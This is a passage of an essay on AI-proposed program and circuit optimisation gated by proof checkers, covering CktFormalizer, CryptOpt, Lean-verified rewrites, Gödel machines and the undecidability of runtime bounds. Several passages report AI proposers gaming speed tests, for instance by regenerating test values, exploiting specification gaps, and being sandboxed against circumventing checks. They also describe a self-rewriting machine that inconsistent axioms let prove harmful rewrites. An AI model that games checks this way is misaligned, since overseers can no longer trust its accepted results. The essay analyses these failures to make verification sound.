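CktFormalizer, the system that Xiong and colleagues built, connects a language model to the Lean proof assistant. The model describes circuits in CktLean, a hardware language inside Lean, and a compiler translates them into SystemVerilog, a standard language of chip designers. To show that a revised circuit matches the original, the model has to prove

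for all x and t, if H(x, t), then orig(x, t) = revised(x, t),

where x is the stream of inputs, t is the clock cycle and H is a list of assumptions, for example about how the circuit starts up. H deserves close attention, because if its conditions contradict one another, the theorem is true of any two circuits.

In an experiment on 30 design problems, the model had to prove that a circuit matched its specification. When it wrote the circuit, the specification and the proof in one attempt, Lean's kernel accepted 16 proofs. When the model could work step by step and see after each step what remained to be proved, the kernel accepted 19. The difference is small, and even if the feedback helped on three problems and harmed none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

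In the experiment's one-attempt runs, 16 designs had an accepted proof but only 15 passed simulation, so at least one proved design did not pass. The specification may have repeated the circuit's mistake, the translation to SystemVerilog may have introduced an error, or the test itself may have been faulty. The proofs cover only the description in Lean, and nobody has proved that the translation preserves its meaning.

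Problems can also appear after a design has passed simulation. On CVDP, the most demanding of the four benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used, 97.1 per cent of the designs that had passed simulation also passed every check of the physical layout, but only 27.9 per cent passed when the simulation was repeated on the gates of the finished layout. Designs that the same model wrote directly in SystemVerilog did about as badly, so the Lean language is probably not the cause.

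CktFormalizer also has an optimisation loop, which accepted changes without proof. In each round, the model revised the circuit, and the system compiled it, simulated it and measured its area. Of 54 designs that entered the loop, 31 became smaller, 28 of them by more than 5 per cent. The largest reduction was 58.6 per cent, from 196 to 81 square micrometres.

A smaller circuit can still be too slow for its clock. In one case with a tight clock, the original design had a slack of −0.37 nanoseconds. The model raised the slack to +0.35 when it received feedback about timing, but when it received feedback about area alone, the selected design still had a slack of −0.37.

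Xiong and colleagues give a more general rule for cases where area, power, timing and the number of cells all matter. It accepts a change if at least one measure improves by more than a threshold τ and none gets worse by more than a tolerance ε. The CAM would fail this test against ordinary memory, however fast it is, because its area increases by far more than any sensible tolerance.

A badly chosen tolerance can also make the rule accept a change and then accept its reversal. Suppose τ is 1 per cent and ε is 3 per cent. Design A has an area of 100 and a power of 100, and design B has 98 and 102. The rule accepts a change from A to B, because the area falls by 2 per cent and the power rises by only 2 per cent. It then accepts the change back to A, because the power falls by about 2 per cent and the area rises by only about 2 per cent. No score can rank each design above the other, so the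 rule isn't sound, whatever the system's goals are. Setting ε to zero prevents such cycles, but then the rule rejects every trade-off between area and power.

### Hardware compared with software

The logical part of the question is easier for hardware. A circuit with k bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ states, so a checker can in principle examine every state that two circuits can reach together and decide whether they are equivalent. No method can decide this in every case for programs with unlimited memory. In practice the advantage is smaller, because two circuits with 500 bits of memory each can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, and a solver may run out of time. A procedure that rejects a change whenever the solver fails to reach an answer is still sound for equivalence, but it will reject some good circuits.

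The physical part is harder. Software's running time on a real processor also has to be measured, but a system can measure a new program within seconds and restore the old one if the new one is no better. A new chip takes months or years to design and make, so the decision to build it has to rest on calculations of its timing and power. With reconfigurable chips called FPGAs, a system can load a new circuit, measure it and restore the old one if necessary, although the same circuit usually runs more slowly on an FPGA than on a chip made for it.

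One equivalence proof covers every chip made from a design, but unlike copies of a program, each chip can have its own defects and will age at its own rate. The manufacturer therefore has to test every chip, and a system that relies on a chip for years has reason to keep testing it.

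## Letting AI propose faster code and a proof checker accept it

Rejecting a program wastes only some computing time, whereas rejecting a chip design may waste months of work. An unreliable component, such as a language model or a program that makes random changes, can therefore write thousands of candidate programs, and the system installs only those that pass the acceptance gate. To pass, a candidate needs a proof that it is functionally equivalent to the program it would replace, so nobody has to trust the component that wrote it.

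Suppose that 1 per cent of the programs an AI proposes are correct, and that tests catch 95 per cent of the faulty ones. Out of 10,000 proposed programs, 100 correct and 495 faulty ones pass the tests, so more than four in five of the accepted programs are wrong. If a better AI proposes correct programs half the time, about 5 per cent of those accepted are wrong. With tests alone, the share of accepted programs that are correct therefore depends on the AI. A proof checker that requires a proof of correctness accepts no faulty programs from either AI, though it accepts at most 100 programs from the worse one, compared with up to 5,000 from the better one.

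Tests become even less reliable when the system keeps the fastest candidate, because a program can easily run faster by skipping part of the work. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. In one system, an apparent sixfold speedup came from a program that regenerated the test values instead of storing them. An audit of GPU routines that another system had accepted found correctness failures in 39.5 per cent of them. A third system, which combined a limited formal check with a language model as judge, accepted 33.8 per cent of the programs it should have rejected.

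Even when the proof checker accepts only code proved to meet its specification, an AI that tries everything will eventually find any gap in that specification, like the one that allowed the search program that always reports "absent".

### The old program as the specification

Ye and colleagues use the old program as the specification instead of writing a separate one. Anyone can run the old program to see what it does, and it can be as slow and simple as its author likes.

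Ordinary binary search fails this requirement because it can return a different result from linear search when the list is unsorted or contains duplicates. The version that keeps halving the list until one record remains finds the first of several matching records, as linear search does, so a proof restricted to sorted lists can succeed.

Ye and colleagues describe a guarded replacement, which could handle unsorted lists by running the new program only if a condition holds. Here it would check whether the list is sorted, then run binary search if it is and linear search if not. This returns the same result as linear search on every list, but checking the order of a million records takes up to 999,999 comparisons, about as many as the linear search would have needed. To save time, the system has to prove that every component that calls the search passes it a sorted list. It can then install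 binary search without the guard.

### Random changes to cryptographic code

*CryptOpt* (2023), by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, uses a proposer with no intelligence. The system speeds up arithmetic modulo large primes, which browsers need for secure connections. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that turns a mathematical description of this arithmetic into a simple program, with a proof in Coq that the program is correct. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL has replaced several unverified routines with code from Fiat Cryptography. Ordinary compilers translate such programs into rather slow machine code, so experts have often written the fastest versions by hand in assembly language, which specifies individual processor instructions.

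CryptOpt searches for a fast assembly version as follows:

1. It translates the program into assembly in 20 different ways, choosing the order of operations and the instructions at random.
2. It makes a random change to one version, either moving an operation to another permitted place or replacing an instruction with one that does the same job.
3. It runs the old and new versions on the processor many times, in random order, and compares their median times. It keeps the change unless the new version is slower.
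4. After 1,000 changes to each of the 20 versions, it continues with the fastest for another 180,000.
5. A checker compares the final version with the program from Fiat Cryptography.

In one small example, two changes reduce the code from 17 instructions to 11. The first moves an addition one place earlier, so that it can use the carry from the previous addition directly and the code doesn't have to save it. The second uses an addition instruction that doesn't require clearing the carry first.

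The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for every output. It rewrites the formulas into a standard form, for example by sorting the terms of each sum, so that (x + y) + z and z + (y + x) become identical. If the two programs' formulas match for every output, the programs are equivalent. Kuepper and colleagues wrote the checker in Coq and proved that it accepts only equivalent programs. Users of the checker have to trust Coq, the description of the processor's instructions and the tool that turns the checker into a runnable program, but not the random search.

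Checking the largest function took 315 seconds. At that rate, checking all 200,000 changes would take two years. But only the final version gets installed, so only that version needs a proof.

Across ten AMD and Intel processors, the resulting code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. Multiplication for the curve that Bitcoin uses was 2.62 times as fast as with GCC, but for two other curves it was 2 to 3 per cent slower. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that the functions for those two curves are so large that a single random change has too little effect for the timer to detect.

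CryptOpt improved little on code that experts had already optimised. Kuepper and colleagues put its arithmetic into two versions of a complete cryptographic operation from the OpenSSL library. One went from 530,000 processor cycles to 524,000, and the other got slower, from 455,000 to 461,000. CryptOpt did best on recent Intel processors, where its versions were the fastest of all those tested. It can rerun its search on a new processor without the study of that processor's peculiarities that an expert would need.

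### Language models that also write the proof

CryptOpt can reorder and replace instructions, but it will never replace linear search with binary search. Ye and colleagues let a language model change the algorithm itself. In their experiments, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, received a function in Lean and had to write a faster one, along with a Lean proof that the two are equal.

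The acceptance check has to work even if the AI looks for ways around it. It places the AI's work in a fresh copy of the project, where the AI cannot change the original function. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rejects definitions that make the compiler run code other than the code in the proof. It also rejects proof steps that rely on running compiled code, so that Lean's kernel checks every proof step. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler to translate the new function correctly.

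The first experiment used 189 short functions from the Verina benchmark. The agent found a faster version with an accepted proof for 156 of them. The first attempt produced no speedup for 54 functions, and a second attempt succeeded for 21 of those.

One of the functions finds the length of the longest rising subsequence in a list of numbers. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, so a rising list of 20 numbers produces about a million combinations. The agent's version starts at the end of the list and records in a table, for each number, the length of the longest rising subsequence that begins there. This takes a few hundred steps for 20 numbers and ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the timing inputs. The proof was harder to find than the program, because the two versions work through the list in different ways. The agent had to prove a lemma that links every table lookup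 to a recursive call of the original, for each remaining part of the list and each possible preceding number.

The largest speedup, 128,292 times, came from replacing a loop that adds up terms with a formula, just as n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the first n whole numbers. Such cases raised the geometric mean speedup over all 189 functions to 1.851, but the median was only 1.117, and 85 of the 156 improved functions gained 25 per cent or less. Gains of this size are hard to tell from noise. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs and found an average "speedup" of 1.12. They therefore ran each pair of programs nine times in alternating order, but some of the smallest gains may still be accidental. Proving that two programs are equivalent does not show that one is faster.

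The second experiment used whole applications. Few exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system in which agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and test each translation against its original. In 17 translated applications, the agent chose which functions to rewrite and produced 92 faster versions with proofs the checker accepted, for a geometric mean speedup of 1.864. One original function removed duplicates from a list by searching the whole result after every insertion, and the new version removes them in a single pass.

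The applications gained much less. They ran faster in 47 of 51 test scenarios, with a mean speedup of 1.12. Speeding up a function shortens only the time spent in that function. If a program spends 23 per cent of its time in functions that become 1.864 times as fast, the whole program becomes about 1.12 times as fast. An agent improving an application therefore has to measure where the application spends its time before writing any proofs.

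The optimised applications also took, on average, almost seven times as long as the original programs, because translation into Lean had slowed them down so much. They beat the original in only 3 of the 51 scenarios. The proofs show that the new functions match the Lean translation, not the original program. Across all 40 programs that Aqueduct translated, the translations passed 87.7 per cent of the tests that the originals passed. An error in the translation survives the optimisation, because the proof guarantees that the new function repeats it.

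### Correct but slower

AI-proposed code can pass every correctness check and still make programs slower. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a language model to imitate Wyvern, a compiler tool that postpones a calculation until the program needs its result. This saves time if the result often goes unused, but otherwise slows the program, which has to keep track of what it has postponed. A tool called Alive2 compared each rewritten program with the original and rejected any that behaved differently.

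Alive2 at first rejected 19 programs, mostly because of syntax errors. After receiving the error reports, the model repaired all 19 within nine attempts. But the accepted programs took 0.2178 seconds on average, 97 per cent longer than Wyvern's 0.1104 seconds, and only 9.8 per cent of them ran faster than Wyvern's. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to a subset of slow programs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the median time was also 75 per cent higher, at 0.0579 seconds compared with Wyvern's 0.0331.

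The model postponed fewer calculations than Wyvern did. It probably learned this from its training examples, since Wyvern had left 73 per cent of those functions unchanged. Singh and colleagues think that verification made the model cautious, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because its training included no verdicts from Alive2 and few of its programs failed the check. An equivalence check also does not discourage leaving a program unchanged, since an unchanged program is always equivalent to itself.

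Liao and colleagues also check speed, using the processor model mentioned earlier. In their system, LPG, a language model turns a replacement that works for particular numbers into a general rule. For example, if a shift can replace multiplication by 8, the general rule uses shifts to replace multiplication by any power of two. A compiler can then apply the rule to every program it translates, so one proof covers many uses. LPG accepts a rule only if it passes Alive2 and the new instructions need fewer micro-operations, the small steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. LPG generalised 90 of 102 replacements. Of the 81 that involve only whole numbers, it generalised 74, compared with 35 for an earlier tool without a language model.

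Alive2's verdict is sometimes weaker than a proof for every input. Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times. With a limit of ten passes, it would cover binary search only on lists of up to 1,023 records. When a check takes too long, LPG can also repeat it with half as many bits per number. Liao and colleagues warn that a rule proved for one width may fail for another. For example, keeping only the last eight bits of a number doesn't change an eight-bit number, but it can change a longer one.

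### Is efficiency ever proved?

The four systems divide the work in much the same way:

| System | Proposer | How the system checks behaviour | How anyone knows it is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuepper and colleagues | random changes | verified checker, final version only | timing on the processor during the search |
| Ye and colleagues | language model | proof checked by Lean | timing on fixed inputs |
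| Singh and colleagues | language model | Alive2 | timing after acceptance |
| Liao and colleagues | language model | Alive2 | count of micro-operations in a processor model |

None of them proves that the new program takes less time. Liao and colleagues come closest, because the micro-operation count is exact for a short sequence of instructions without loops, provided that the processor model is right. But fewer micro-operations don't always mean less time, for the same reasons that fewer comparisons don't.

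Kuepper and colleagues describe an older system, Denali, published in 2002, that went further by producing both a program and a proof that no faster one exists, under a model of one particular processor. Denali gave a solver claims such as "no program can compute this in at most 8 cycles". If the solver refutes this claim, a program of 8 cycles or fewer exists. If it then proves the same claim for 7 cycles, 8 is the minimum. Denali used binary search to find the number at which the answer changes. The method worked only for very short programs.

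The language models in Lehre's experiments, described earlier, also proved bounds on cost, but nobody measured the running time. Ye and colleagues suggest requiring both a proof and a measurement, with a cost model in Lean such as the one in CSLib. For the search example, the agent would have to submit a proof that the new search returns the same positions, a proof that it needs fewer comparisons on the relevant lookups, and a timing on the actual machine. The second proof would show that the gain isn't limited to the inputs used for timing. The timing would show whether the constants hidden by the comparison count cancel the gain.

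### Proof as a fitness test

The larger ambition behind these systems is to use proof as the fitness test in an evolutionary search for better programs. An animal may take its whole life to show how fit it is, and it is tested only by the dangers it happens to meet. A test suite is much faster, but it too covers only the cases it happens to include. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof within seconds, and an accepted proof covers every situation that the theorem mentions. Other people can easily repeat the check without trusting whoever found the proof, so even rivals could adopt one another's improvements. If this worked for whole AI systems, it would make progress faster and safer.

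The systems above support only part of this argument. A fitness test has to rank the candidates, while an equivalence proof only separates the permitted ones from the rest. CryptOpt makes 200,000 decisions by timing candidates and only one by running the checker. Proof allows the search to try changes that might be incorrect, but the search still needs something else to guide it.

Specifications are a harder problem. Cryptographic arithmetic has an exact mathematical definition, and a compiler has the source program to compare its output with. Even in these cases, proving equivalence isn't always enough, because two programs can compute the same result while one reveals a secret key through its running time. Kuepper and colleagues' theorem covers outputs and memory but not timing. For timing, they rely on a separate argument that neither the original program nor the random changes ever make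 a branch or a memory address depend on a secret.

Most other software has no exact specification. Ye and colleagues point out that specifications are hard to write and that even careful ones contain errors. The old program can serve as the specification only if the new one should behave in exactly the same way, which rules out repairs. A check that required the new program to match the faulty binary search in Java's library would reject the corrected version, because on a list of 1.1 billion records the old program overflows and crashes, while the new one returns an answer. Alive2 uses a more lenient rule, which requires the same result only where the old program's behaviour is defined. This rule would allow the repair in C, where the overflow is undefined.

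Every such relaxation is itself a specification, and someone has to decide what it may ignore. Ye and colleagues excluded functions that read files or communicate over a network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Programs that calculate with rounded numbers would need a tolerance, and programs that run several tasks at once would need a rule about which orders of events are acceptable. If the proposal is to let the customer lookup tolerate misspelt names, the old program doesn't define the correct results for those names. Before a proof can start, somebody has to decide which misspellings count as a match and what the lookup should return when two customers fit equally well.

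## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

The systems in the previous section speed up other programs, and none of the changes they accept affects their own proof checkers. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite all of its own code, including its proof search. The program accepts a rewrite only after proving that it will increase the program's expected reward over its remaining lifetime, after accounting for all the resources the rewrite uses, so a proof of functional equivalence is not enough. Moser and colleagues class the design as a proof-carrying gate.

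### Solver, proof searcher and axioms

The machine's software has two parts that run side by side. The solver does the ordinary work, such as looking up account numbers, and can be any program. The proof searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile. If it finds both, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the proof searcher or both.

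The designer supplies the axioms from which the proofs start:

| Subject of the axioms | What they describe | In the search example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each instruction changes the memory | what a comparison does |
| Rewards and costs | what each instruction costs and which events earn a reward | 1,000,000 points for a correct answer, minus 1 for each comparison |
| Environment | which inputs can arrive, and how probable they are | 10,000 more lookups, each equally likely to be for any record |
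| Initial software | the machine's own code and memory at the start | the text of the linear search and of the proof searcher |
| Utility function | the quantity to maximise | expected total points until the machine's life ends |

The standard axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the list. The software can include a description of itself because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

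The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. In the search example, the program's text doesn't show whether the list is sorted, but the machine can read the list and record its contents at that moment as a theorem.

### The target theorem

The utility of a situation is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

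u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, t is the current step and T is the last step. E is the expected value, given s and Env.

Before a rewrite, the machine has to prove a target theorem about a particular moment t₁:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

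The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog at t₁. If it is 0, the machine continues as before, including searching for other rewrites. The theorem therefore states that switching at t₁ yields more expected reward than continuing to search. The time t₁ must be in the future because checking the theorem takes time, and the machine doesn't use a proof that arrives too late.

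Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥. A gate using it would not be sound in the sense defined earlier, because it would also accept changes that make no difference.

The same inequality applies to hardware changes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that will run for 100 years proves that spending 10 of them building faster hardware is worthwhile.

### Installing binary search

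Suppose the machine holds a million unsorted records and uses linear search. The proposed switchprog sorts the records and installs binary search. The environment axioms imply that 10,000 lookups will still be to come at t₁, all for records in the list. Both methods always answer correctly, so the rewards are equal and only the costs matter:

- Switching costs at most 20,000,000 points for sorting and 20 for each lookup, or 20.2 million in total.
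- Using linear search for all 10,000 lookups costs about 5 billion points.

This doesn't yet prove the target theorem, because a machine that keeps searching may soon find an even better rewrite. But no rewrite can reduce the remaining losses below zero, so waiting can gain at most 20.2 million points, about as many as 40 linear lookups lose. If at least 41 more lookups arrive before the proof searcher can produce another rewrite, switching now is better, however good that rewrite would be.

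The machine can prove this easily if 41 requests are already waiting and its software always serves requests before it resumes the proof search. Otherwise it has to predict what its proof searcher will do, which may take as long as running the searcher. The figure of 20.2 million also assumes that no later rewrite undoes the gain, so a machine that keeps its proof searcher needs some reason to trust its successor's proofs.

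The inequality doesn't include the points lost while finding the proof, because points lost before t₁ are lost whether or not the machine switches. But if the proof search takes so long that only 30 lookups remain, sorting would lose more points than it saves, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps linear search.

A machine that accepts only good rewrites can still lose points overall. If each step of the proof search also subtracts a point, a search of 10 billion steps for a rewrite that saves 5 billion points leaves the machine worse off than if it had never searched. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) nevertheless call adding a proof searcher to an existing program "always harmless". They argue that if the proof searcher takes half the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for it. But without the proof searcher,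 that computer would run the original program twice as fast.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite based on a proved target theorem is globally optimal, meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another. This follows because the machine can either switch at t₁ or continue searching, and the utility of continuing already accounts for every rewrite it might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, continuing would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

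The argument also covers the effects on later rewrites. Suppose a switchprog speeds up lookups but damages the proof searcher. The utility function sums all rewards until the end of the machine's life, so it accounts for the rewards lost because the damaged searcher no longer finds improvements. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate level for improving how it improves itself.

Switchprog is "globally optimal" if, in the words of *The New AI*, none of the alternatives that further search could find is "worth waiting for". It need not be the best possible program, so a slow proof searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify. For example, the method described earlier, which reads every thousandth record of a sorted list, is much slower than binary search. Installing it can still be globally optimal if the proof searcher would need years to find binary search.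 If the searcher would find binary search before the next lookup, waiting is better. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the result is relative to the initial proof searcher.

It also depends on the utility function. If the designer forgot to reward correct answers and only penalized comparisons, the best program would again be the one that always reports "absent". Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen utility function leads the machine towards a poor program. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the current one. This prevents it from adopting a function that gives huge rewards for nothing, but it can also preserve the designer's mistake.

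*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* presents a proof that its scheme for self-improvement is equivalent to the Gödel machine and has the same guarantee. If the proof is correct, the scheme's guarantee also has the same limits.

### When an axiom is false

Suppose the machine holds the sorted list 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31, 40 and adds new account numbers at the end. One of its environment axioms states that every new number is larger than all earlier ones. The list will therefore stay sorted, so the machine can prove that binary search gives correct answers with less computation, and it installs binary search.

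Later the company takes over another firm's customers, one of whom has the number 10. The machine puts that record after 40. A binary search for 10 now reads 25, 12 and 8, then reports that the customer doesn't exist. Linear search would have found the record. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the number 10 could never be added at this point.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another. The axioms in this example were consistent when the machine switched, so protecting it from harmful rewrites requires axioms that are true as well as consistent.

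The damage can spread further if the machine observes the 10 after the 40 and records it as a theorem, because that theorem contradicts the axiom. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof then exists of the target theorem for any switchprog, however harmful, including one that erases every record.

Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities reduce this danger. If the axiom gave each new number a 99.9 per cent chance of being larger than the earlier ones, the 10 would be unlikely but would not contradict the axiom. The machine could still make a harmful rewrite if the true chance were much lower. He adds that real hardware also makes errors, so a realistic machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

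### Hutter's algorithm

A year earlier, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, had described an algorithm that uses proofs to speed up a given program p\* but never changes itself. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes its main idea as searching the space of all proofs instead of the space of all programs. It runs three processes at once:

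- Process A, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the same result as p\*, and that p never takes longer than a bound t, process A adds p and t to a list.
- Process B, also with 10 per cent, calculates the listed bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- Process C, with 80 per cent, runs that program for a limited number of steps. If it doesn't finish, process C doubles the limit and starts again with whichever program is then the best.

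For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x:

d = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t)

c = 40 × 2^(L + 1) × O(L²)

All lengths are in bits, and L is the length of the proof. Hutter illustrates the result with matrix multiplication. The usual method takes about 2n³ operations for two n × n matrices, while a known faster method takes a multiple of n^2.81. Given only the usual method, the algorithm would match the growth rate of the faster one. It would also match any even faster method that can be proved to work, including one nobody has discovered yet.

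The additive constant c makes this useless in practice. A proof of length L may come after all the shorter ones, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible proofs. If we replace O(L²) with L² and assume a billion steps per second, c has these values:

| Length of the proof | c, in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (5 characters of text) | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 years |
| 100 bits (about 12 characters) | 1.0 × 10³⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ years |
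| 1,000 bits (125 characters) | 8.6 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁹² years |

Finding a proof of 100 bits would take over two billion times the age of the universe, and even that length is unrealistically short, because the formula to be proved must contain the text of both programs. The constant d is also enormous, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ if p and t together take up only 50 bits. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He notes that process A can continue where it stopped when the next input arrives, so c is added to the running time only once, and that better theorem provers could reduce the constants.

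Hutter's algorithm would never replace linear search with binary search, because it requires a replacement to give the same result on every input, including unsorted lists. A Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its own utility, so it can ignore lists that it will never search. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage of his design. Another is that a Gödel machine can speed up its own proof searcher, while Hutter's is fixed.

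Hutter's algorithm cannot be proved equivalent to p\* from the axioms it uses, a point Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would also prove those axioms consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving that from the axioms themselves. A gate restricted to the same axioms would therefore reject Hutter's algorithm as a replacement for p\*.

### The cost of the first proof

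Schmidhuber's proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs, rather than testing the proofs directly. This can save much time, because a program of a few lines can write a very long proof. Shorter programs get larger shares of the search time. If there are 64 possible instructions, a program of 10 instructions gets 1 part in 64¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take about 10²¹ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps per second.

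The method is still asymptotically optimal, because 64¹⁰ is a constant. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can remove such constants by rewriting its proof searcher. It could also reuse programs that found earlier proofs. But the original searcher has to find the first proof without this help.

Some proofs are easy to find. Schmidhuber's example is a machine whose solver begins with a very long preparation phase, although it could earn rewards immediately by pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. He also points out that the machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either option, only prove which is higher.

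Schmidhuber answered the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard. He argued that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on computers, and that humans face the same fundamental limits. The objection has weakened since then. His optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, so a designer could start with a language model. The agent that Ye and colleagues tested proved many of its rewrites correct, but those proofs only had to show that two functions were equal. Proving a target theorem also requires axioms about the machine's environment and future.

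### Axioms for an uncertain world

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine that has improved itself, and the lack of suitable axioms is probably the more lasting obstacle. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about uncertain environments by arguing that the designer can add the standard axioms of probability, and that researchers routinely prove theorems about learning from random data. A machine can therefore reason about uncertainty, but the designer still has to specify which environments are possible. For the customer lookup, that means stating how many requests will come, for which accounts, and how long the system will stay in use. Few rewrites are provably useful if the axioms allow almost any future, but the axioms may be false if they exclude too much.

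Small improvements are especially hard to prove. Hardware axioms that gave the rough bounds calculated earlier for a million numbers would justify replacing linear search with binary search, because the gap between them is so wide. But if the axioms established only that binary search takes between 300 and 2,100 cycles, depending on the caches, a version that saves 2 per cent would have almost the same range. The machine could not prove from these bounds that the new version is faster. It would need an accurate model of the caches and of future lookups.

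A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". His claim about humans seems wrong for many ordinary improvements. Programmers choose between search methods by timing them, though they can't prove which will be faster next month. A Gödel machine could also use timings, but only if its axioms specified how past measurements relate to future performance. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider proofs of higher utility hard to obtain for learning systems judged by noisy observations, and require statistical evidence instead.

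### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber revised the target theorem to make it easier to implement. They represent the future by a continuation, an explicit description of what a program will do next. The theorem then compares two continuations from the same state s:

u(s, {wait until t, then run switchprog}) > u(s, {continue running the solver and the proof searcher})

The machine can search for such a theorem in two ways. It can derive theorems from the axioms until one has this form, or it can start with a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimisation, and try to settle the inequality on a copy of its memory before time t. The second method resembles that of the language-model systems in the previous section.

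Bas Steunebrink described the state of the project in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and modify their own code while it runs. On an ordinary desktop computer, they have about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. He considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on describing the system's own rules of operation inside a program that runs on it. It was unclear how well theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself.

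Three years later Steunebrink was working on a different approach. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives his reasons:

- Proofs rely on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately.
- Systems that modify themselves on the basis of proofs gradually lose trust in their successors, for reasons of logic.
- Finding changes that are both significant and provably beneficial takes either "tremendous foresight or intractable search".

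He instead proposed a system that makes small, reversible changes without first proving anything about them, then keeps or drops each one based on experience.

Schmidhuber's group has also worked on self-rewriting without proof. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* describes the group's Huxley-Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, as a partial implementation of the original Gödel machine idea, and calls the formal proofs nearly impossible to implement. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine relies on evidence of how well the rewritten agents perform.

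## Improvements that no checker can recognise

Better axioms and a faster proof searcher would let a Gödel machine prove that more improvements are useful, but the search example alone shows that there would always be some it could not prove useful.

### A search that depends on another program

Take any program M that needs no input. From it we can build the following search of a sorted list:

```
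search_M(list, target):
    n = length of the list
    run M for log₂ n steps, rounded down
    if M has not halted, use binary search
    otherwise, compare the target with every record
```

search_M finds the target whether or not M halts. If M never halts, the search spends about log₂ n steps on M and about as many comparisons on binary search, so it takes O(log n) time. If M halts after 50 steps, the search still uses binary search on shorter lists, but once the list has 2⁵⁰ records, it reads all of them and is no faster than linear search. So search_M takes logarithmic time exactly when M never halts.

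Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program M, whether M ever halts. If a gate could decide for every search of this form whether it takes logarithmic time, we could solve Turing's problem by building search_M and submitting it to the gate. So no such gate can exist, even though every search it would have to check is correct and finishes in at most linear time. Testing would not help either, because if M halts after 50 steps, the shortest list that reveals the slow behaviour would take up about 4.5 million gigabytes at four bytes per record.

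Arguments of this kind are standard. Emanuele Viola posted one on a forum for theoretical computer scientists, in answer to the question *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?* He proved that no program can determine how fast another program's running time grows, even if that program is known to take polynomial time. Gajser (2013) started from his answer in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* and proved that no program can decide whether a given machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. York University sets its students a similar proof as an exercise.

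For search, the argument above assumes a computer that can jump straight to any record and receives the length along with the list, as ordinary programs do with arrays. Xu points out in *Are runtime bounds decidable for anything nontrivial?* that Viola's construction takes linear time just to find the length of its input, which is too slow for a logarithmic search. On Gajser's multi-tape Turing machines, which read their input one symbol at a time, a logarithmic limit is decidable. A machine that meets the limit can never read past some fixed point of the input, so a finite number of trials is enough to check whether it does. But such a machine could not perform binary search in logarithmic time anyway.

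### Fast searches without a proof

A gate that requires proofs doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject any search that comes without a proof. However, in any sound proof system whose proofs a program can check, some fast searches have no proof for even the best proposer to find.

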